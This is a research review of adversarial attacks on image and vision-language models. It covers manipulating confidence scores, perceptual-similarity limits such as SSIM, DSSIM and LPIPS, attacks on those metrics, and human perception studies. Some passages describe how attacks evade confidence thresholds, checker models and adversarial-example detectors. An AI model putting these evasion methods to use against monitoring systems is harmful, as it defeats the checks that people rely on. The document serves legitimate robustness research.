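The underconfidence attack needed a median of 43 queries per image. Obadinma and colleagues describe the attacks as effective at low noise levels such as 0.05. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, 0.05 is about 13/255, above the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255.

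Obadinma and colleagues prove that ECE under the maximum miscalibration attack can reach at most 1 − q/K, where q is the accuracy and K the number of labels. In the worst case, every wrong answer has 100 per cent confidence and every right answer has 1/K, the lowest value at which a label can still tie for first. For this model the limit is 0.991. The attack reached 0.606, which they attribute to the limited number of iterations. The stopping rule probably also kept ECE below the limit, because the underconfidence part of the attack stops once the top two labels are within one percentage point of each other, which can happen with both at 50 per cent.

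The overconfidence attack looks fairly mild when measured by ECE, because a model that is always certain has an ECE equal to its error rate, about 0.12 here. It looks more serious if a system uses a confidence threshold to reject answers. Mean confidence is 99.6 per cent, so only about 4 per cent of answers can have a confidence of 90 per cent or less, but about 12 per cent of answers are wrong. A system that accepted every answer with confidence above 90 per cent would therefore accept well over half of the errors.

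Raising confidence took more queries than lowering it. Starting from about 90 per cent, a 10-point increase took an average of 36.5 queries on this model, and a 10-point decrease took 8.5. But the increase requires a larger change in logits. With two labels, going from 90 to 99 per cent raises the logit lead from 2.2 to 4.6, while going from 90 to 80 per cent lowers it to 1.4.

An attack can do harm with only small changes in confidence if they alter how the answers rank by confidence. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) gives the example of a dog image that the model labels incorrectly, but with slightly higher confidence than an image it labels correctly. No confidence threshold can then accept the correctly labelled image and reject the dog. The system has to reject both, which makes it less useful, or accept both and pass on an error.

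### The 2026 study of vision-language models

In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to models that answer written questions about images. They changed only the image, within an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and required every character of the model's answer to stay the same.

The study covered four models and three sets of questions. For each combination of model and set, it used 1,000 questions, half of which the model had answered correctly. It tested seven ways of estimating confidence. Some use the probability of the words in the answer, and others use small classifiers that predict from the model's internal activations whether the answer is right.

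Khanmohammadi and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well each estimate separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that every wrong answer ranks above every right one. Before the attack, the median over the seven estimates was between 0.72 and 0.83 in each of the twelve combinations. After the attack, it was 0.09 or lower in all of them. Of the 84 individual results after the attack, 83 were below 0.5 and the other was 0.52.

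These figures are for an attacker who knows which answers are right, and who lowers the model's confidence in those and raises it in the wrong ones. Khanmohammadi and colleagues treat this as a worst case, although someone preparing a single image can often tell whether the model's answer is correct. They also tested an attacker without this knowledge, who lowers confidence where it starts high and raises it where it starts low. They ran this version on only two of the seven estimates, and AUROC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46.

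To measure the practical effect, they set a threshold that let through 10 per cent of wrong answers on unaltered images. Under attack, it accepted up to 84.8 per cent of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. In one combination, the accuracy of accepted answers fell from 74.4 to 18.2 per cent, whereas accepting every answer would have given 50 per cent. After adjustment for how often the models are normally wrong, the threshold did worse than accepting everything in 8 of the 12 combinations. When they aimed the attack at the estimate the threshold used, the threshold did worse in all 12.

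A second model that checks the first model's answers helped only while the attacker had no access to the checker. The checker's mean AUROC was 0.655 on unaltered images and 0.571 on images built to attack the first model. It fell to 0.480 when the attacker could query the checker's scores and to 0.287 when the attacker had full access.

The attack needs full access to the answering model and a separate calculation for each image, and the altered images did not transfer well to other models. Saving them as JPEGs at quality 50 reduced the range over which the attack could move confidence by a quarter to two-thirds. The study also left out methods that query the model several times and compare the answers.

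*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studied language models that state their confidence in words or numbers. It compared attacks that could change the model's answer with attacks that had to keep the same answer, and found only minor differences in how much the stated confidence shifted.

### Which decisions depend on confidence

Confidence scores affect decisions most directly when a system defers to a person because its confidence is below a fixed threshold. Even without a threshold, people may use the score to decide how closely to check an answer. Obadinma and colleagues cite user studies in which people relied more on a system when it reported high confidence, and trusted it less after a few confident errors.

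Some systems use low confidence to reject images of things the model was never trained to recognise. Top-1 success has no clear meaning for these images, because the correct label isn't among the model's classes, so every answer is wrong even before an attack. *Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) reports that CIFAR-10 models had an average confidence of 53 per cent on such images before an attack and 100 per cent after it. Detectors that caught close to 85 per cent of the unaltered images missed up to 99.8 per cent of the adversarial ones. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) reports a similar weakness in a small network that estimates its own uncertainty. After the attack, accuracy on the images the network accepted fell sharply at every rejection threshold.

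Confidence and logits can also help detect attacks. Ozbulak and colleagues proposed flagging any image whose top logit is far above the normal range for its label. One version of the rule wrongly flagged only 0.009 per cent of genuine images on a ResNet-50. The rule can catch attacks that keep running after they have succeeded, because these produce extreme logits, but an attacker who knows the rule can stop earlier. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that detectors often look convincing against fixed attacks but then fail against attackers who know how they work.

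Attacks on confidence alone can also be harder to detect. Obadinma and colleagues tested three existing detectors on CIFAR-100. One detector's AUROC for distinguishing attacked from unaltered images fell from 0.90 with the ordinary Square Attack to 0.54 with its underconfidence version. The AUROCs of the other two fell from about 1.00 to 0.90 and 0.71, respectively.

A fall in confidence doesn't affect a system that uses only the label, as long as the label stays the same. If a phone files each photograph under the model's top answer and discards the probabilities, a fall from 99 to 52 per cent doesn't change where the photograph goes. The narrow flip from the start of this section would misfile it, even though the change in confidence is much smaller. A system with an 80 per cent threshold is likewise unaffected by a fall from 99 to 85 per cent.

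## Experiments that limit an attack by its DSSIM or SSIM score

Hao and colleagues limited the pixel changes their attack could make and calculated DSSIM only after altering the images. Other researchers set a maximum DSSIM score in advance, and the attack searches for the most effective change that stays below it.

A DSSIM or SSIM limit is harder to enforce than a pixel budget. If the L-infinity budget is 8/255, the attack can clip any pixel that has changed by more than that. SSIM depends on windows of neighbouring pixels, so there is no such simple correction. Most attacks instead add a penalty that grows as the score moves past the limit.

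### The 2018 limits for faces, irises, signs and flowers

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, limited their attack by its DSSIM score because they thought norm distances failed to capture what people see as distortion. They attacked models built by transfer learning, in which a developer copies the early layers of a large public model (the teacher) and trains the rest on a small dataset to make a new one (the student). Their attacker has the teacher's parameters but not the student's.

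To make the student mistake one person for another, the attack alters the first person's photograph until its activations inside the teacher resemble those of the second person's photograph. If the student copied its layers up to that point, its later layers receive almost the same input as they would for the second person. The attack minimises

D(T(x′), T(xₜ)) + λ · max(d(x′, x) − P, 0)²,

where T gives the teacher's activations at the chosen layer, D is the L2 distance between two sets of activations, xₜ is the target photograph, d is DSSIM and P is the limit. The second term is zero as long as DSSIM stays below P, so the attack gains nothing by staying far below the limit. With P = 0.003, a DSSIM of 0.005 gives a squared excess of only 0.000004, so λ has to be very large for the penalty to matter. Wang and colleagues chose λ by trial, making it large enough to enforce the limit tightly.

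DSSIM in this experiment was (1 − SSIM) / 2, using the multi-scale version of SSIM, so a limit of 0.003 means a similarity score of at least 0.994. The face model recognised 65 public figures with 98.55 per cent accuracy. At a limit of 0.003, the attack made the model misidentify the source photograph as the target person in 92.6 per cent of 1,000 random pairs of photographs. Untargeted attacks always succeeded, with five possible target photographs for each source.

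| Task | DSSIM limit | L2 distance | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.003 | 8.17 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 0.005 | 9.035 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 0.01 | 7.77 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | 0.003 | 13.52 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

Wang and colleagues set all four limits by looking at altered images and judging which changes were unnoticeable. They don't say how many people looked, for how long or on what screen. The limits therefore reflect what the attack's designers could see in their own images, and someone seeing the images for the first time might have chosen different limits.

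The paper also gives two different limits for traffic signs. The main results and the example images use 0.01, but a later experiment that varies the attacked layer uses 0.005. The later experiment reports the same best success rates as the main results, 43.7 and 95.35 per cent, so one of the limits is probably a misprint.

The success rates don't show which limits were strict, because the student models were built differently. The face and iris models copied every layer except the last, the traffic-sign model copied 10 of 16 layers and retrained the others, and the flower model retrained all its layers. Most attacks on the flower model failed because the student no longer resembled the teacher.

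Flowers have a lower DSSIM limit than traffic signs, whichever of the two traffic-sign limits is correct, but their distance in the L2 column is 1.7 times as large. Texture could explain this. Suppose half of a photograph is completely flat, half has texture with a standard deviation of 50, and the score is ordinary SSIM. A DSSIM limit of 0.003 then allows noise of about ±7.8 grey levels in the textured half alone, or about ±0.8 in the flat half alone. Petals and leaves usually have more texture than a painted sign. Image size also affects L2, and the paper doesn't give the image sizes for the four tasks.

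Wang, Yao and colleagues report in *Risks of Transferring Knowledge from Deep Models*, a poster on the face experiment, that most of the changes were in the hair and around the edges of the face, where they could be well hidden. We would expect this from the SSIM formula, since those areas have high local contrast.

Wang and colleagues followed the public tutorials for Google's and Facebook's machine-learning tools to build two more student models, one to classify flowers and one to distinguish ants from bees. At a limit of 0.001, a third of the limit used for faces, the attack succeeded 96.5 per cent of the time on the flower model and 88.0 per cent on the ant and bee model.

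### Fawkes and the limit of 0.007

Two years later, an overlapping team more than doubled the DSSIM limit for faces, to 0.007. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) presents a program that alters people's photographs before they post them online. A face-recognition model trained on the altered photographs learns the wrong features and fails to recognise the same people in unaltered pictures. Fawkes changes training data, so it is a poisoning method and not strictly an evasion attack. But its changes must also be hard to see, and it uses the DSSIM limit to keep them so.

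When the user and the company used the same underlying face model, the company misidentified every test photograph of the protected person once the limit was above 0.005. In their summary of findings, Shan and colleagues describe changes below 0.007 as imperceptible, but in the results they call a change at that limit "barely detectable by the naked eye". The second description is a weaker claim, because a barely detectable change is visible to at least some people.

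They note that earlier work had called DSSIM values of up to 0.2 imperceptible, a limit almost 30 times their own. Under the formula (1 − SSIM) / 2, it would allow an SSIM as low as 0.6. Differences in images and formulas may explain part of the gap, but two limits this far apart can't both mark the point at which people start to notice changes.

The average L2 distance was 5.44 in Fawkes and 8.17 for the 2018 faces. As with traffic signs and flowers, the experiment with the looser DSSIM limit had the smaller L2 distance.

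A DSSIM limit also doesn't determine how well the changes work. Shan and colleagues tested Fawkes on three commercial face-recognition services, using 50 altered training photographs and 32 ordinary test photographs of one member of the team. Changes calculated on a standard face model protected every test photograph on Microsoft's service, 34 per cent on Amazon's and none on Face++. Changes calculated on a model trained to resist small perturbations protected every test photograph on all three services.

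### The case for limiting structure instead of pixels

The best argument for DSSIM limits comes from comparing them with L2 limits at the same success rate. Wang and colleagues reran their face attack with an L2 limit and adjusted it until targeted success was about 90 per cent, as it had been with DSSIM. The L2 version often left visible "tattoo-like" patterns on faces, while the researchers could see no changes in the DSSIM version.

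Matching the success rates makes the comparison fair, since a weaker attack could easily produce better-looking images just by changing them less. The judging was less careful, because the attack's designers compared the images themselves, apparently knowing which attack had produced each one, and the paper prints only a few examples.

Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, give an example of what norm distances don't measure. They altered a handwritten 3 with two attacks. The first was the elastic net attack, which keeps a mixture of L1 (the sum of the absolute pixel changes) and L2 small. The second started from the first attack's result and improved its SSIM.

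| Distance from the original 3 | Elastic net | Improved for SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10.95 | 10.88 |
| L2 | 2.69 | 2.67 |
| L-infinity | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| SSIM | 0.39 | 0.58 |

The two images have almost identical distances under each of the three norms, but the first is nearly destroyed and the second is still easily read as a 3. A limit on any of these norms would have allowed both images or rejected both.

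Their method splits SSIM into a brightness term and a combined contrast and structure term, and sets a minimum for each. The two terms are easier to optimise separately. On an MNIST classifier trained on adversarial examples, PGD succeeded on 7 per cent of digits at an L-infinity budget of 0.3, while the SSIM attacks and elastic net succeeded on all or almost all. The SSIM attacks had no pixel budget, so this comparison shows only that the classifier's robustness did not extend beyond the kind of change it was trained on.

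On digits, the SSIM attacks' advantage over elastic net was limited to the worst images. The attacks did equally well at any minimum SSIM up to 0.8. Above that, the SSIM attack that started from elastic net's result did best, followed by elastic net and then, slightly behind it, the basic SSIM attack. The gains were larger on CIFAR-10. Against the strongest of three defences, the basic SSIM attack's success rate was 10 per cent higher than elastic net's at a minimum SSIM of 0.8 and 20 per cent higher at 0.9.

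### Floors that protect the label

Hameed and György set minimum SSIM scores of 0.7 to 0.8, far looser than the 0.994 required by the 2018 face limit, because their purpose was to exclude images that no longer showed the original object. When they raised PGD's budget on CIFAR-10 to 20/255, some pictures of aeroplanes and deer turned into recognisable frogs, dogs or birds. They judged that an SSIM of about 0.7 was enough to keep the original class recognisable.

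They could still see alterations in their CIFAR-10 images even at an SSIM of 0.95 or more. An SSIM of 0.95 is a DSSIM of 0.025 under the 2018 formula, about eight times the face limit. A minimum SSIM of 0.8 is therefore reasonable support for claiming that images keep their labels, but calling the changes imperceptible would require other evidence.

In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) studied how well attacks built on one model transfer to another, using photographs of cats and dogs, men and women, and bicycles and motorbikes. They let SSIM fall as low as 0.4 and, within that limit, chose the strength of each attack that fooled the attacker's own model most often. Six of the 13 attacks could use L-infinity budgets from 0.01 to 0.3 (about 77/255).

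The floor applied to the average SSIM of a set of images, so a set would pass if half of its altered images had an SSIM of 0.7 and half had 0.1. The experiment also included crude alterations such as blurring, inverting the colours and covering part of the picture with a black square, so not every attack had to be invisible. Its success rates measure something different from those of Wang and colleagues, even though both studies limited a structural similarity score.

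The table converts the limits to a common scale, using DSSIM = (1 − SSIM) / 2. The conversion does not adjust for differences in software or between ordinary and multi-scale SSIM.

| Study | Limit | As SSIM | As DSSIM | Basis for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, faces | DSSIM 0.003 | 0.994 | 0.003 | Changes unnoticeable to the researchers |
| Shan and colleagues, faces | DSSIM 0.007 | 0.986 | 0.007 | Changes barely detectable to the researchers |
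| Hameed and György, digits and small photographs | SSIM 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.10 to 0.15 | Original class still recognisable to the researchers |
| Alecci and colleagues, two-class photographs | Average SSIM 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.30 | Lowest quality the researchers would accept |

The loosest DSSIM limit is 100 times the strictest. Some recent attacks don't use a fixed similarity limit. *ARMOR++* (Korgialas, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines an L-infinity budget with an SSIM floor that works as a penalty and can change while the attack runs.

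### When the limit is also the evidence

If an attack has to keep SSIM above 0.99, a final score of 0.991 shows only that the limit worked and gives no further evidence about what people would see. The score may even be less informative than it would be for an ordinary compressed or noisy photograph, because the attack searches the images that pass for one that fools the model.

SSIM is insensitive to some changes, such as noise in texture and smooth shifts in brightness, so the search can make these changes large while barely lowering the score. Optimizing the attack's objective is enough to exploit these weaknesses, even if the attack wasn't designed to, because a change that lowers SSIM very little leaves more room within the limit for fooling the model.

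This does no harm when people are also insensitive to the changes, as with noise hidden in hair. Such cases are a large part of the argument for DSSIM limits. It is a problem when people notice a change that has little effect on SSIM, such as a small patch of the wrong colour on a cheek.

Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, use SSIM both to guide an attack and to judge its results. DASH runs ten existing attacks, blends their altered images, and feeds the blend into the next of several rounds. It learns how much weight to give each attack by minimising

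1.3 · p(y) + 1.0 · (1 − SSIM),

where p(y) is the model's confidence in the true label. This is a trade-off with no fixed limit. Lowering confidence by 10 percentage points is worth as much to DASH as 0.13 of SSIM.

On one defended CIFAR-100 model, DASH had an average success rate of 99.8 per cent and a mean SSIM of 0.944. AdvAD, a recent attack designed to be hard to see, had an average success rate of 79.1 per cent and a mean SSIM of 0.832. The averages cover five conditions, four of which include a step meant to clean the image before classification, such as JPEG compression.

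The SSIM comparison favours DASH, because none of its main rivals optimised that score. Even so, the much older Carlini–Wagner attack, which Nafi and colleagues tuned carefully, had a higher SSIM than DASH, with about 0.95 against 0.93 to 0.94 on all three CIFAR-10 models and 0.978 against 0.965 on ImageNet. Its success rate was also close to DASH's when the images weren't cleaned first. DASH's main advantage was that its changes survived cleaning.

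The attacks' objectives explain the difference. Once the label is wrong, further changes to the image don't improve the objective of the Carlini–Wagner attack as tested. DASH keeps lowering confidence in the true label, which makes its images more robust but somewhat less similar to the originals.

LPIPS reverses the order of the two attacks on CIFAR-10, so which one looks less visible depends on the choice of score. DASH's average LPIPS distances were between 0.013 and 0.016, and the Carlini–Wagner attack's were about 0.021. Since DASH wasn't optimising LPIPS in these runs, these distances are better evidence of its image quality than its SSIM scores.

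The supplement to *DASH* replaces SSIM with LPIPS in the objective. On the same CIFAR-100 model, success stayed at 99.8 per cent, but mean SSIM fell from 0.944 to 0.923. This drop would put the Carlini–Wagner attack, which also scored 0.944 on this model, clearly ahead, although the supplement treats the difference as small.

LPIPS also got slightly worse, rising from 0.0139 to 0.0155, even though DASH's objective now penalized it. This is probably because the SSIM term in the objective was about 0.056 and the LPIPS distance about 0.014, so an LPIPS penalty with a similar weight would have had much less influence. The experiment therefore doesn't show that guiding an attack by SSIM is better than guiding it by LPIPS.

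Hameed and György's results show a milder form of the same problem. They improved PGD by keeping the successful image with the highest SSIM from its 20 steps, which raised the success rate at an SSIM floor of 0.8 by about 6 to 11 per cent. They then plotted success against SSIM, the same score they had used to select the images. The plot is still useful because it shows success at every SSIM floor, so readers can apply their own.

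### Attacks on the similarity scores themselves

A similarity score is computed from an image's pixels, so an attacker can try to fool it as they would a classifier. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) tested this on image patches collected by the designers of LPIPS. People had judged which of two distorted versions of each patch was closer to the original, and Ghildyal and Liu kept the 12,227 examples on which all five people agreed.

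They then altered the closer version slightly, until its score placed it further from the original than the other version. They used a one-pixel attack and a PGD attack, which took up to 30 steps and could change each colour value by at most about 4 levels out of 255. The table gives the share of judgements that each attack overturned, counting only examples where the score had matched people's judgement before the attack. DISTS is a newer learned measure designed to tolerate small differences in texture and position.

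| Measure | Agreed with people before the attack | Overturned by PGD | Overturned by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 89.8% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |

LPIPS matched human judgements more often than SSIM did on the unattacked patches, but both attacks reversed LPIPS's judgements more easily than SSIM's. SSIM was the more vulnerable of the two when Ghildyal and Liu used a simpler one-step attack with a larger budget, which reversed 70 per cent of SSIM's judgements and 64 per cent of those of LPIPS with AlexNet. DISTS held up best against PGD but did badly against an attack that changed a single pixel.

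The researchers chose the PGD settings by checking that they could not see the changes themselves, so they again relied on their own eyes for the claim that people's judgements would have stayed the same. The patches were also only 64 × 64 pixels, so each pixel made up a larger part of the image than it would in a full photograph.

These attacks make a similar image score as less similar. An attacker who must stay within an SSIM limit needs the opposite, a visibly altered image that scores as similar. Ghildyal and Liu's percentages don't measure how easy that is, but SSIM's designers showed that it is possible by raising the score of a noisy photograph from 0.30 to 0.93 without reducing its squared error.

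Researchers commonly check one score with another. The second score is a useful check, but it isn't fully independent of the first, because the errors of different scores are related. Ghildyal and Liu took 2,726 patches whose pixels they had shifted slightly to fool LPIPS with AlexNet, and added 20 steps of PGD against the same score. The resulting images overturned 43 per cent of the correct judgements of LPIPS with VGG, 26 per cent of SSIM's and 12 per cent of L2's, although the attack had used none of those three.

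### Similar pixel budgets, very different scores

Even when nobody deliberately attacks the score, studies with almost the same pixel budget report very different values. With a budget of 8/255, Hao and colleagues found a DSSIM below 0.0092 for every altered ImageNet photograph. Nafi and colleagues set a budget of 7/255 for L-infinity attacks, and two of these, DI-FGSM and PI-FGSM++, had mean SSIM scores of 0.914 and 0.905 on ImageNet.

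Those means correspond to a DSSIM of 0.043 and 0.047 under the formula (1 − SSIM) / 2, or 0.094 and 0.104 under 1 / SSIM − 1, the formula in the program that Hao and colleagues name. Under the same formula, the averages from Nafi and colleagues are about ten times the maximum in Hao and colleagues' study. Nafi and colleagues tried several settings for the attacks they compared with DASH, so the budget behind these two results may not be exactly 7/255, but a small difference in budget could not produce a gap this large.

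The choice of images may contribute to the difference between the two studies. Both used ImageNet, but Hao and colleagues kept only photographs that all their models classified correctly, which might favour certain kinds of picture. Plain backgrounds lower SSIM sharply, so a different share of them would change the scores. In Nafi and colleagues' results, DI-FGSM had a mean SSIM of 0.905 on a CIFAR-10 model and 0.921 on a CIFAR-100 model trained by the same method. This gives a rough idea of the dataset's effect, which is much smaller here than the difference between the two studies, though both CIFAR datasets consist of tiny pictures.

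The attacks also differ, and an L-infinity budget doesn't determine how many pixels change. In a flat window, noise that changes every pixel by 8 grey levels lowers SSIM to about 0.48, while changing only a quarter of the pixels by 8 lowers it to about 0.79. Hao and colleagues attacked ordinary models, starting from the unaltered photograph and moving in steps of 1/255. Nafi and colleagues attacked models trained to resist such changes, and their methods accumulate momentum across steps and so may push more pixels to the limit.

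A third possible cause of the gap is the software. The dssim program departs from standard SSIM in several ways, while Nafi and colleagues give the standard formula but don't name a program, window size or treatment of colour. Scoring both sets of altered photographs with the same version of one program would show how much of the gap comes from the software. Running both attacks on the same photographs and models would then separate the effect of the attacks from that of the images.

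## Studies in which people judge the altered images

To find out whether anyone can see an attack's changes, researchers have to ask viewers, and the result depends on the question.

### Four different questions

Researchers can ask viewers at least four things about an altered image:

- Can you see any difference between this image and the original?
- Does this image, judged on its own, look modified?
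- Which of these versions looks better?
- What object does this image show?

An attack can pass one of these tests and fail another. If it turns the white wall behind a cat pale blue, anyone who has both photographs will notice, but a person who sees only the altered one has no reason to suspect a change. Some viewers may prefer the blue wall, and everyone will still see a cat. If an attack adds faint noise to a photograph that already has a watermark, viewers may find no difference from the original but still say that the altered image looks modified, because of the watermark. Viewers would notice a black square over the cat's back with or without the original to compare, but they would still recognise the cat.

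The right question to ask participants depends on who might catch the attack. A moderator checking uploaded photographs usually has no original to compare them with, but a company that suspects tampering with its own files has the originals.

*Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes image quality, or how much people like a picture, from image fidelity, or how closely it matches a reference. A sharpened photograph may score well on quality and poorly on fidelity. The human judgements behind LPIPS concern fidelity rather than quality.

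### When a change becomes noticeable

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) asked people to categorise altered thumbnails from MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) reports that participants could put two altered thumbnails in different categories even when both were the same L0, L2 or L-infinity distance from the original. The same norm limit may therefore preserve the label in one altered image but not in another.

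Sen and colleagues wanted a more sensitive test, because people notice small changes to a normal-sized photograph well before they mistake the object in it. They recruited 68 workers on Mechanical Turk and showed them photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen an alteration step by step, and stopped when the picture first looked different. The researchers used ten kinds of alteration on each photograph, two from attacks (PGD and FGSM, a simpler attack that takes a single gradient step) and eight of their own design. Four extra trials contained a sudden, obvious change, and the researchers analyzed data only from the 42 people who stopped close to it every time.

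None of the distances tested matched perception, because the just-noticeable versions of a photograph did not all lie equally far from it. In one comparison, two alterations each changed 288 red values in the cat photograph by a uniform amount. The median participant noticed the changes at 62 levels when they were scattered over the picture and at 37 when they were around the cat's eyes. L1, L2, L-infinity and every other norm that depends on the size of the changes would put the first image 1.7 times as far from the original as the second. L0 gives the same distance for both, but it fails on other pairs because it ignores how much each value changes.

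1 − SSIM did no better. For just-noticeable versions of the panda, its values differed clearly between FGSM and changing every pixel by the same amount. Distances between activations in the last hidden layer of Inception v3 were also misleading. For the macaw, the median distance was 13.6 with PGD and 1.8 with scattered red dots, although people found both changes only just noticeable. PGD had targeted that network, which probably explains the larger distance.

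The L3 distance, the cube root of the summed cubes, varied least across the just-noticeable images, but it still varied considerably, and three photographs are too few to justify replacing L2 with L3 in general. However, researchers had seldom chosen their norms on better evidence. Of 32 papers that Sen and colleagues surveyed, 27 used pixel norms, and about half of those did so because earlier papers had.

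### Rating the damage beside the original

Fezza and colleagues studied how bad the changes looked rather than when they first became visible. In a laboratory, 18 people viewed 360 altered images side by side with the originals and rated each from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). The images came from 12 ImageNet photographs and six attacks, each at five strengths chosen to cover the whole rating scale. The researchers compared the average rating for each image with fifteen image-fidelity measures and three norms. The table shows some of the rank correlations.

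| Measure | Rank correlation with the average rating |
|---|---|
| MAD, which estimates the most apparent distortion | 0.973 |
| PSNR, a logarithmic form of mean squared error | 0.958 |
| L2 distance | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.939 |
| L0 distance | 0.915 |
| L-infinity distance | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that norms are unsuitable for judging adversarial examples. Their results support this for L-infinity, but L2 ranked the images slightly better than SSIM did. L2 and PSNR put images of equal size in the same order, so they have the same rank correlation. PSNR's higher linear correlation, 0.962 against 0.914 for L2, comes only from its scale.

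The wide range of strengths also makes high correlations easier to achieve. The weakest FGSM setting allowed changes of about half a grey level and the strongest allowed 102. Most reasonable measures would give these different scores, but that doesn't show that a measure can rank two images with similar amounts of damage.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Stealthiness Assessment of Adversarial Perturbation*, object that the five-point scale treats all invisible changes the same. They had 60 observers judge 10,586 altered images from twelve attacks, with 15 observers for each image. Observers had five seconds to look for a difference from the original. If they saw one, they rated how annoying it was, on a scale from 0 to just under 80. If they didn't, they opened a grey map of the pixel differences and magnified it until something appeared. A difference visible at 5 times magnification scored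 80, one visible only at 20 times scored 95, and one that never appeared scored 100.

Of the existing measures, PSNR correlated best with the observers' average scores on this dataset, but its linear and rank correlations were both below 0.89. In one pair of images, PSNR was slightly higher for an FGSM image than for one made by an attack that shifts pixels (28.35 against 27.36), but observers gave the FGSM image 0.33 out of 1 and the other 0.58. Liu and colleagues therefore trained their own measure, A2SM, which extracts features with two neural networks and gives more weight to patches that have changed a lot or show something important. Its linear correlation with the observers' averages was 0.984, and its rank correlation was 0.978.

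Those correlations are for the dataset that Liu and colleagues built, so A2SM could do worse on attacks outside it. The scale also switches at a score of 80 from measuring how bad the image looks to measuring how much magnification the difference map needs, which depends mainly on the size of the pixel changes. So images that score 80 and 95 may look equally unaltered to someone without the map.

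The observers may also have agreed less than the final scores suggest, because the published rule discards any score outside the 95 per cent confidence interval of the mean. With 15 observers, this interval extends only about half a standard deviation on either side of the mean, so the rule would remove around 61 per cent of normally distributed scores.

### Same or different after one second

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, gave viewers much less time. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw two images for one second each and said whether they were the same, as in the test used by the designers of LPIPS. They collected about 14,000 answers, five for each of 2,800 pairs. They tested seven attacks at three strengths each, always against a classifier trained to resist that attack. The table shows the percentage of answers that were "different".

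| Attack | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 | 7 | 11 | 39 |
| L2 | 8 | 12 | 51 |
| JPEG, which alters the compressed form of the image | 6 | 16 | 51 |
| StAdv, which moves pixels | 8 | 17 | 37 |
| ReColorAdv, which changes colours | 14 | 42 | 75 |
| PPGD, with an LPIPS limit | 7 | 9 | 25 |
| LPA, with an LPIPS limit | 14 | 27 | 45 |

Viewers also called 4.1 per cent of identical pairs different, so the results for the weakest settings were close to the false-alarm rate. The 39 per cent for 8/255 was far above it, although Hao and colleagues describe that budget as generally imperceptible. Changes may be more or less visible in an attack on an ordinary classifier, but this result shows that a budget of 8/255 does not by itself make changes imperceptible.

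The word "imperceptible" is also too strong for LPA. Laidlaw and colleagues report that LPA cut the accuracy of their most robust ImageNet classifier to 2.4 per cent while remaining imperceptible, but they ran that test at medium strength, where 27 per cent of people's answers were "different".

They then calculated the average LPIPS distance for each attack at each strength and compared it with the percentage of "different" answers. The linear correlation was 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet. Their version of LPIPS leaves out the weights learned from human judgements, so the correlation does not depend on them.

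### SCOOTER: images judged on their own

Some attacks set no norm limit on pixel changes. They may recolour objects or redraw parts of the picture, and their designers often say the results look natural. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *SCOOTER* with 346 participants and six such attacks. Three of the attacks change colours and three use diffusion models, a kind of image generator.

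Each participant rated 50 unaltered photographs and 50 images altered by one attack, in random order and without seeing matching pairs. The scale ran from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Participants first had to pass tests for colour-blindness and for understanding the task, and six further images were used as attention checks. Of the 128 people invited to the first experiment, 74 gave usable ratings.

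To pass, an attack had to produce images with nearly the same average rating as unaltered photographs. An ordinary significance test can't establish this, because a small study may fail to detect a large difference. Fazlija and colleagues instead used an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that the averages differ by more than a chosen margin. They set the margin at 0.2 points in either direction and ran two one-sided tests, one against each limit. An attack passed only if both tests rejected this assumption, which happens when the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2.

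If the estimated gap is 0.05 and the interval runs from −0.25 to 0.35, the difference is not significant in an ordinary test, but the attack does not pass because the true gap could be larger than 0.2. If the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.09, the difference is significant but small enough for the attack to pass.

| Attack | Method | Success against the model | Average rating, altered | Average rating, unaltered | Gap |
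|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Shifts hue and saturation | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Recolours selected regions | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Recolours regions using typical colours | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion, keeping the layout | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion, staying near the original | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion, redrawing the whole image | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

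None of the six attacks passed the equivalence test. Fazlija and colleagues used 50 more sets of ratings to test a seventh attack, GA-DMI-FSA, which was built to transfer between models. It had a gap of 1.01 and also failed. The p-values for the upper limit were all close to 1, so a test in the other direction would show very clearly that each gap was larger than 0.2. Failing the equivalence test doesn't prove a difference by itself, since a study with too few ratings would also fail.

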